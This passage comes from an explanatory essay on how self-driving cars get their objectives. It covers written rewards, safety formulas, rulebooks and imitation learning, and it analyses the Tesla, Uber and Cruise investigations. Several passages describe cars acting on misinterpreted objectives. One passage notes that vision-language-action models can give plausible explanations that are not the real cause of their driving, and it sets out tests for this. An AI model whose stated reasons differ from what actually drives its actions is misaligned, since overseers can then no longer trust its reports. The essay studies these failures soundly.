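*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that engineers will leave things out of the rewards they write. It treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. That evidence is reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind.

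The toy formula for passing a double-parked van has no term for ambulances. If no ambulance ever appeared on the streets the engineers had in mind, a formula with a 500-point penalty for blocking one would have produced the same driving there. The omission is therefore not evidence of which formula the engineers would have preferred, and the car should treat both as possible.

Now an ambulance comes up behind the taxi while an oncoming car is fairly close. Under the original formula, the penalty is 60 points for waiting and 114 for passing, so the taxi waits. Under the formula with the extra term, the penalty for waiting is 560. A cautious planner judges each action by its highest penalty under any plausible formula, so it compares 560 with 114 and passes the van to clear the way.

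More generally, the method gives each candidate formula a probability:

probability of a candidate ∝ prior probability × exp(β × S) ÷ Z

Here S is the score the candidate would give to the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The number β is larger if the engineers are assumed to be good at writing rewards. Z corrects for candidates that would give a high score to almost any behaviour. Calculating Z exactly would require working out how the car would drive under every reward the engineers could have written, which is impossible in practice, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

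"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a small grid world. The designer's reward favored reaching a target quickly and taking dirt paths over grass, and the training map contained no lava. On a new map with lava, a robot that optimized this reward as written drove through the lava, while a robot using inverse reward design went around it. In some versions the designer had not given the robot a category for lava, and the method still helped it stay away.

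Inverse reward design is harder to apply in traffic than in a grid world. The robot could go around the lava, but a car in a junction may have no clearly safe option, and stopping there is itself dangerous. The method's caution also depends on which candidate reward functions the engineers include. If they add one that heavily penalises pulling out in front of an ambulance, both waiting and passing score very badly, and the method no longer gives the taxi a clear answer. Inverse reward design therefore makes a car less likely to treat an action as acceptable because engineers did not penalise it, but they still have to decide which uncertainties it should account for.

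### "Safe distance" and "unless necessary"

Engineers could also take objectives from traffic law, which records much of what people want from drivers. But legislators wrote these laws for people, who know roughly what phrases like "a safe distance" mean without being given a number.

A safe distance depends partly on things software can measure or estimate, such as both cars' speeds and the road's grip. It also depends on how hard the car ahead might brake, which the software cannot measure. Allowing for every possibility, including the car ahead stopping instantly, would make normal traffic impossible. Any definition of a safe distance therefore includes a judgement about what other drivers can reasonably be expected to do.

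Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put this judgement into a formula. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It covers hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and the duty to avoid an accident when a driver can do so without causing another. For following another car, the rule is:

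minimum gap = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b₁ − v₂² ÷ 2b₂

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v₁ and v₂. The rear car's response time is t, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b₁, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b₂. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

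Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The rear car would cover that distance in about two seconds at its initial speed, which is close to the gap many learner drivers are told to keep.

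A fairly simple proof shows that this gap prevents rear-end collisions. While the gap is larger than the minimum, the rear car can drive as it likes. When the gap falls to the minimum, the rear car must brake once its response time has passed, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The cars cannot touch during this period because the formula assumes the worst combination of acceleration and braking. If the rear car has stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe, and the same argument then applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to check the model for motion along a lane and confirmed that it rules out collisions.

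The proof depends on its assumptions, though. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 40-metre gap is 5 metres too short in the worst case. The minimum gap would rise to about 65 metres if the car ahead were assumed to stop instantly, and fall to 13 if the rear car were assumed always to brake at 8 m/s². Any of these gaps could be called a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the assumed values, since larger gaps protect against more kinds of behaviour but slow traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

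The model also covers only part of what people want from a self-driving car. It is meant to guarantee that a car never causes an accident, but the car can still be in one that someone else causes. A car could also keep a safe distance from everything around it while blocking a fire engine.

"Unless necessary" is harder to formalise than "safe distance", because choosing a number does not define it. To follow the rule "do not brake hard unless necessary", the software needs to know which purposes justify hard braking. Avoiding a child does, avoiding a pigeon does not, and avoiding a dog is open to argument. The software also has to consider alternatives, such as steering around the dog. If a car follows too closely, it will often have to brake hard, and a literal version of the rule would excuse it every time, even though the car itself created the need.

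### Ranking the rules

Rulebooks specify when one rule should give way to another. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a possible path breaks it, with 0 meaning full compliance. Engineers rank the rules. In a fully ranked rulebook, the planner compares paths on the most important rule first, and a lower rule matters only when the paths tie on every rule above it.

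Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way around it crosses a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses, provided the other lane is clear. This is a workable version of "do not cross unless necessary", because the car breaks the lesser rule only when obeying it would mean breaking a more important one.

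How a rule measures violations matters as much as its rank. A speed rule that gives 0 for staying below 45 km/h and 1 for anything else treats 46 and 90 as equally bad. If a more important rule forces the car above 45, the speed rule adds no penalty for going even faster. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent speeding by the amount over the limit.

A ranking prevents one of the worst results of a cost function, where enough seconds of delay can outweigh any risk of a collision. But a strict ranking can make the taxi too cautious. Passing the double-parked van carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, while waiting behind it carries practically none. If the top rule is to minimize the probability of a collision, the taxi will wait until the van leaves. Engineers can avoid this by treating tiny risks as zero, but then they have to decide what counts as tiny, which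 is much like choosing a penalty.

Someone also has to choose the order in which the rules are ranked. In one of nuTonomy's tests, the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. With clearance ranked above lane-keeping, it planned a path over the lane boundary to leave more room. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer.

In another test, a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the car planned to swerve and hit a vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the engineers treated collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than those caused by others, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. A company worried about lawsuits might well choose to rank collisions by fault, even though the people in both vehicles might not want it to.

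That test resembles a trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle in which someone must choose who gets hurt. Censi and colleagues take such problems seriously for self-driving cars, but their experiment suggests they are rare. To make the collision unavoidable, they had to make two vehicles appear without warning about 12 metres ahead and limit the car to fairly gentle braking. A trolley problem also assumes that the car knows exactly what each choice will lead to, which it almost never does with a fraction of a second left. In most emergencies, braking hard is the best choice under any reasonable ethical theory. The failures in this section have more ordinary causes, such as a penalty that is too small or a term that nobody included, and solving the trolley problem would not help an engineer decide how heavily to penalise each second over the centre line.

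A bigger difficulty for rulebooks is the number of rules. NuTonomy's working software had about 15. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They thought every priority below human safety was open to debate, and that governments should settle the most important ones after public discussion.

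Adding a rule to a rulebook can also change what the car does in situations it used to handle well. A rule added at the very bottom only breaks ties, so it doesn't change any choice the existing rules already settle. But a missing rule about stopping for school buses belongs near the top, where it can override those choices. Engineers who add such a rule therefore have to retest the old situations as well as test the new one.

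## Objectives learned from human driving

When engineers train a car on human driving, they choose the recordings and a formula that measures how closely the software matches them. They don't decide how the car should treat a double-parked van, which the software learns from the drivers in the recordings. Because there is no list of penalties or rules to check for mistakes, testing the first premise on such a car requires examining how imitation works and where it goes wrong.

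### Matching the recordings

Behavioural cloning, a basic form of imitation learning, trains a neural network to copy recorded human driving. Each recording pairs the sensor data at each moment with what the driver did. During training, the network receives the sensor data for one moment and outputs an action or a short path. A formula measures the gap between this output and the driver's choice, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the network's settings to shrink it. After many repetitions, engineers test the network on recordings they kept out of training.

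Even the formula for closeness can give a dangerous path the better score. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the road, and half the recorded drivers passed 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half 1.5 metres to the right. A network that always goes right has a squared error of 0 on half the recordings and 9 on the other half, an average of 4.5. A network that drives straight into the branch is 1.5 metres away from every driver, for an average of 2.25, so it gets the better score. Developers can avoid this problem by having the network output several paths with a probability for each. Rare events are harder to deal with because the score is usually an average over all the recordings. If one hour in 10,000 contains an ambulance, a network that ignores ambulances can score almost as well as one that responds to them correctly.

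The recorded drivers also have bad habits. A car that learns to speed from them is a clear example of a misinterpreted objective, since it does what it was trained to do but breaks the law. Developers can remove the speeding drivers from the data, but then someone has to define bad driving, which brings back part of the work of writing rules.

### How small errors compound

Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. If the software drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its cameras show the road from a position few recorded drivers were in. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which may take it even further from where they drove. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that software that errs with probability e per step in the situations an expert gets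 into can make as many as eT² errors over T steps of driving by itself.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives how errors accumulate over a drive of T steps. If the car has probability e of making an error at each step, the probability that its first error comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the car never recovers, that error spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself. The expected number of spoiled steps is then about eT²/2 when errors are rare.

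If driving software makes ten decisions, or steps, a second and errs once in 10,000 steps, a 100-second drive has 1,000 steps and about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one error. If the car cannot recover, an error spoils about half the drive on average, so the expected number of bad steps is about 48. If the car recovers from each error within a second, or ten steps, the expected number is about 1. Doubling the length of the drive raises the expected number to about 187 without recovery and about 2 with it.

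Ross and colleagues get the slower growth by correcting the software on its own mistakes. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), first trains the software on an expert's drives. The software then drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it got into. Engineers add these answers to the data, train the software again and repeat the process. The number of errors now grows in proportion to eT, multiplied by a factor for how much one error costs before an expert could put things right. (The error rate e now refers to the situations the software itself gets into, so it may be higher than before.)

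They tried this on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. When the software was trained only on a human's laps, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., software trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. A car that has stopped too close behind a van could get stuck for much the same reason.

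DAgger helps only if recovery is possible. When a single error can ruin the rest of the drive, the extra factor is as large as T and the total is back to eT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method can avoid this growth without some further assumption, even if the software can practise and learn from what happens. In ordinary lane-keeping, a car that has drifted can usually steer back in a second or two, but a car that has turned into oncoming traffic may be unable to recover. Corrections for such cases are also the hardest to collect, because developers can't safely put a human driver in front of an oncoming lorry to record how they avoid it. Developers can get some of these corrections from simulation instead.

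### Braking because the brake light is on

Software can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks trained on the same drives. One receives a camera image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. This works almost perfectly on the recordings. On the road, however, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light comes on, so it can drive straight at a pedestrian. The second network has less information but learns to brake in response to the pedestrian.

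Causal confusion occurs when driving software treats a signal that accompanies an action as the reason for it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) credits de Haan and colleagues with identifying the phenomenon in imitation learning. Earlier researchers had noticed that giving a driving network a history of its recent movements tended to make it drive worse, but they had not traced this to causal confusion.

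The dashboard example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple simulated tasks and Atari games. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One network also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, the one given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

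Causal confusion is a different fault from copying speeders. Engineers can apply the earlier test for wrongly learned goals to imitation by asking what a human driver would have done in the same situation. A human would have braked, even with the dashboard light off, for the pedestrian, so the network had not learned what the drivers were doing, whereas the speeding car had. In both cases the car ends up with an objective that differs from what people want, and the first premise requires only that.

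De Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They trained a single network that can ignore any chosen part of its input, so that each possible set of causes gives a different version of the network. They then either asked an expert about the situations in which the versions disagreed most, or let the versions act and favoured those that earned the most reward. They say the first approach asks the expert far fewer questions than DAgger. The second needs a reward function, which is one of the things imitation was supposed to replace.

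*Fighting Copycat Agents* points out that researchers tested this remedy in simplified settings where they had added the misleading signal themselves. On a street, nobody has a list of the misleading signals. Brake lights in the next lane, a green arrow for turning traffic and the movement of the car behind all tend to accompany a driver's decision to go or stop. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) still tested its own remedy on two simple control tasks, one of them balancing a pole on a cart.

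### Recorded drives and interactive tests

An open-loop test compares a planner's choices with a recording, which stays the same whatever the planner chooses. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next. A planner can fail closed-loop tests completely even if it does very well in open-loop tests.

Suppose a driver starts or stops braking 40 times in a ten-minute recording, sampled ten times a second. A program that repeats the driver's previous action is right at 5,960 of the 6,000 moments, or 99.3 per cent. If the same program has to drive a car that is already moving, it never brakes, because it no longer has a driver to copy. *Fighting Copycat Agents* studies this form of causal confusion and describes it as widespread.

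De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues that come closer to real driving. Wang's team trained two networks to drive in the near-photorealistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and gave one of them the car's recent path as an additional input.

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
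| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions (lower is better) | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A developer who chose by the first row would pick the driver that does worse on every other row. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so that row is weak evidence by itself, but the three driving measures agree. This single comparison, made in a video game, shows that the rankings can reverse but not how often.

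An open-loop test can also give a good planner a poor score. If the recorded driver waited behind a van and the planner would have passed it safely, the test counts the difference as an error. The test can't show what would have happened next, either. If the planner slows down early, the car behind it in the recording carries on as before and may pass straight through it. Open-loop tests are still an easy way to find a planner's gross errors on real sensor data, but a high score is weak evidence that a learned driver has the right objective.

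### Models that explain their driving

Some of the newest learned drivers are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and can output both text and a path for the car. Developers often start with a model already trained on enormous amounts of text and pictures. They hope that its general knowledge, such as what a flood looks like, will help in situations that driving data rarely contains.

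The chip maker Nvidia developed one such model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its team added written reasoning to driving data, partly by hand and partly with an automatic labelling system. They trained the model on a large scale with labelled examples and reinforcement learning, and built an evaluator based on a language model to judge the reasoning. They also tested the model in a car.

Other developers rely on learning to different degrees. Wayve, a British company, builds its system around a single end-to-end network and has also experimented with models that generate commentary on their own driving. In 2024, Tesla moved most of its driving software to an end-to-end network that uses cameras without lidar and is trained on clips from customers' cars. Waymo also uses large learned models, but it keeps lidar, radar, detailed maps and separate safety checks. None of the three publishes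 enough for an outsider to work out what its cars would do in a given situation.

A model that writes "slowing for the pedestrian" has learned to produce both that sentence and the car's path, and the sentence can be plausible without being the reason for the path. Such explanations may therefore not restore the insight engineers lost when they gave up the separate stages of a modular system. The explanations in the training data may also be wrong, because a person or program labels each recording afterwards and has to guess why the driver braked. A model could learn to mention a pedestrian whenever one is visible but brake in response to the brake lights ahead. Chatbots can likewise explain an answer without mentioning the cue that determined it.

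Engineers can measure how much the stated reason matters by changing one thing at a time. They could take 100 scenes in which the model's output gave a pedestrian as the reason for slowing, remove the pedestrian from each and run the model again. If it still slowed in 90 of them, the pedestrian was not the main reason. They could also keep the pictures the same and replace the model's sentence with "the road is clear". If the path stayed the same, the sentence had little influence on it. Grading explanations with a language model can show whether they fit the scene, but it cannot replace either experiment. The experiments matter because the Pong and Grand Theft Auto networks that matched the recordings best were relying on the wrong information.

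### Unwritten habits

The best argument for learning from human driving is that drivers do a great deal that nobody has written down. They edge forward at a blind junction until they can see, leave extra room for a wobbling cyclist, and slow down when a ball rolls into the street because a child may follow it. A rulebook that covered every traffic law would miss much of this behaviour, but a network can learn it from recordings even if no engineer has thought of it. In ordinary traffic, a learned objective may therefore be closer to what people want than any formula or rulebook.

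A bad habit is harder to remove when a network has learned it from human driving. Tesla's rolling stop was a written function, so the regulator could read its conditions and object to them, and Tesla could switch it off. If a network had learned to roll through stop signs from Tesla customers' driving, there would be no such function to read or disable. Tesla could remove the rolling stops from the data and retrain the network, but it would then have to test whether the habit had gone and whether anything else had changed. It could also add a written rule requiring a full stop, but the rule would work only when the software recognised the sign.

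### Tesla's red-light investigation

On October 7, 2025, the American regulator NHTSA opened the largest public inquiry into a driving system that is mostly learned, an investigation of traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving. It covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. The two most common types were driving through red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of these Teslas appear to have stopped completely before entering the junction.

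These are driver-assistance cars, so a human was supposed to be watching and could have braked. Much of the investigation therefore concerns whether drivers had enough warning to step in. The investigation is also relevant to the fourth premise, because several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA took this as a sign that the problem may be repeatable, and understood that Tesla had since dealt with that junction. Fixing the problem there does not show that the software has stopped making the mistake elsewhere.

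The reports cannot show whether a learned objective was at fault. Suppose a Tesla stops at a red light and then drives off while the light is still red. It may have mistaken the next lane's green arrow for its own signal, which would be a sensing error. It may have learned to go when the cars beside it go, which would be causal confusion. Or it may have copied impatient drivers. Some owners complained that the car's screen displayed the wrong colour, which suggests a sensing error in those cases. However, the part of the network that controls the screen may not be the part that chooses the path.

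The agency has asked for much of the evidence that would help narrow down the cause. By December 3, 2025, it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla that day, requires a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the software classified the signals and lane markings, whether that was correct, what the car planned to do and what it showed the driver. It must also describe any conflicts between what the display indicates and what the car plans. If the software correctly registered a red light and planned to drive through it anyway, sensing was not the problem. Even then, the logs might not show whether the network had learned the wrong cues or copied bad driving.

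The letter also asks how many miles the cars drove with the software switched on. Without that figure, the 58 incidents and 80 reports can't be converted into a rate to compare with human drivers, who also run red lights. Some violations go unreported, and several reports may describe the same violation. Tesla also issued a software update the week news of the investigation came out, according to Carrier Management (2025), and a retrained network may behave differently from the one that caused the complaints.

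Tesla's answers were originally due on January 19, 2026. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the company got five more weeks to go through thousands of records by hand. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla then got until March 9 to hand over crash data such as video. NHTSA (2026) later moved the deadline for describing software changes to April 13. On March 20 the agency agreed to another partial delay, recorded in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The case was still a preliminary evaluation at that point, in which the agency looks into whether a safety defect may exist. No recall, upgrade or closure appears to have followed. Electrek explained that an upgrade in March 2026 concerned a separate investigation into crashes in poor visibility.

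The public may not learn much from Tesla's answers. In the visibility investigation, nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page were either redacted or contained Tesla's requests to redact them, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

A newer complaint concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which have no supervising driver to overrule the software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency estimates that about 1,000 cars are affected and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. Software could easily learn to speed past schools from human drivers, but a car would also speed if it failed to recognise that the lower limit was in force. NHTSA has not yet opened an investigation, and *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*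 (Lambert, 2026) puts the deadline for deciding whether to do so at around January 21, 2027.

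## Two crashes traced to design assumptions: Uber 2018 and Cruise 2023

Nobody outside Tesla can yet tell why its cars ran red lights, because the public has not seen what the software detected and planned. Investigators of two earlier crashes had this kind of information and published much of it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The records of these crashes make it possible to test the second premise, that a car acts on its built-in objective, and the third, that a flaw in the objective can cause severe harm.

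### Tempe, March 18, 2018

The fullest account of Herzberg's death is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m., the car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test loop, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the median where there was no crosswalk.

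The Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 350 feet away. At 44 mph, the car could have stopped in a little over 200 feet, even with fairly gentle braking. But the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
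| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the previous positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object each time. It assigned no goal to objects it classified as unknown, so with no previous positions to use either, it treated them as stationary.

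Uber's system also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it consistently classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes even that failure to a design that did not account for jaywalking.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it detected an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

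If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the software would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It selected the second response 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

The Volvo's factory automatic emergency braking could have helped, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory braking on. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because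 the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the factory system could detect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was going.

The other safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the centre console, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

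### The one-second delay

One diagnostic test is whether the car would have acted well with perfect information about the scene, and until 1.2 seconds before the impact it probably would have. If the software had consistently identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it would have kept her earlier positions and could have predicted her path. The changing labels were therefore a sensing error, and discarding her earlier positions was a flaw in the prediction software. The software also lacked a crossing goal, which should have been a requirement.

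The last 1.2 seconds of the crash, unlike the earlier part, involved a misinterpreted objective. By then the software had established that something was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent. It had wrongly labeled the person a bicycle, but the correct label would have led to the same one-second delay. During that second, the software was designed to prioritize avoiding unnecessary hard braking over slowing down for a person. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely, so it treated an impact at 39 mph as no worse than one at 20 mph.

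Avoiding false braking is still a reasonable aim. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these involved unnecessary braking, but a car that often brakes unnecessarily is clearly a danger to the people behind it. Uber's mistake was to accept a delay in real emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms, and to rely on one person to compensate for that delay.

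On the other diagnostic question, a better optimiser probably would not have made the outcome worse, since it might have found a way around Herzberg during the delay. As with the taxi stuck behind the van, the objective could still have been at fault, because the delay was a fixed rule that better planning would not have removed.

The harm done by the delay is harder to determine. Under the limit of 5 m/s³, braking took 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, the car would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph if it had started braking immediately. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The limit on how suddenly the car could brake therefore mattered at least as much as the better-known delay. But the software had already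 lost more than four seconds to sensing and prediction errors. The Uber crash only partly supports the third premise, because the flawed objective removed the last chance to soften the impact but did not create the emergency.

### San Francisco, October 2, 2023

After its crash, Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Neither report is fully independent, since Cruise paid for both. Stanford CIS (2024) pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted.

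At about 9:29 p.m., a woman walked into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It began braking 0.25 seconds before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

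The software had correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either would enter the Cruise car's lane, but not what might happen if they hit each other, which its requirements should have covered. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her, mainly because people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

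Exponent's figures suggest that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the woman if its software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, although Exponent wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even then. It calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so software that braked in response to the first collision would have had about two seconds to spare. A robotaxi can therefore do as well as a careful human and still miss a chance to prevent an injury.

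The car dragged the woman after hitting her. Its collision-detection system used the latest information about where nearby objects were to work out which part of the car had hit something. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane, so the system wrongly classified the crash as a side impact.

A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph and travelling about 20 feet. It was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

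A camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Cruise's remote assistance staff had little chance to intervene, since the car moved off within two seconds. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the staff saw.

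### Leaving the traffic lane after a crash

Cruise made its cars pull over after some collisions because this is often safer than staying in a traffic lane, where they can cause another crash.

With perfect information, the car would have recognised a frontal collision and made an emergency stop, so in that sense the dragging was a sensing error, made worse by a map error. But the pull-over rule was also faulty, because it had the car drive on after an apparent side impact with a possible person, without establishing where that person was. The collision system treated everything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a possible person. Someone hit by the side of a car can also end up under it, so the car could have made the same manoeuvre even after correctly identifying a side impact. The full list of responses is redacted, so other conditions may have applied, but none of them stopped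 the car on October 2.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it was programmed to keep looking for a safe place to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block. A car that was better at pulling over, for instance because it could compensate for a wheel that wasn't turning properly, would have dragged the woman further. "Leave the traffic lane after a crash" was therefore a misinterpreted objective, although it took a sensing error and a map error to trigger it.

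This crash supports the third premise better than Uber's does, because driving off was itself the harmful act. The extra harm is hard to measure, since two cars had already hit the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said only that the manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

Both crashes strongly support the second premise. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to Cruise's San Francisco crash. The Uber car delayed braking and the Cruise car pulled over because each was designed to do so. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctioning electronics, so it would have offered little protection against either crash.

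### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's engineers worked out overnight that the car had moved again after the impact. One of them posted this at 3:45 a.m. in an internal channel with 77 employees. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before that day's meetings with the mayor's office, the federal regulator NHTSA and the California DMV.

Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging in any of those three meetings. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the whole crash and wait for questions, but poor internet connections probably stopped officials from seeing it clearly or in full. In notes from preparation for the NHTSA meeting, the company's deputy general counsel had described the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise also told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying so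 for hours after its senior leaders learned this was untrue. The leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision and left out the Nissan.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, and its employees said they discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies that day. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled them. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators, and could not determine which video the DMV had seen. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had sent NHTSA a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

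### Were these failures of management?

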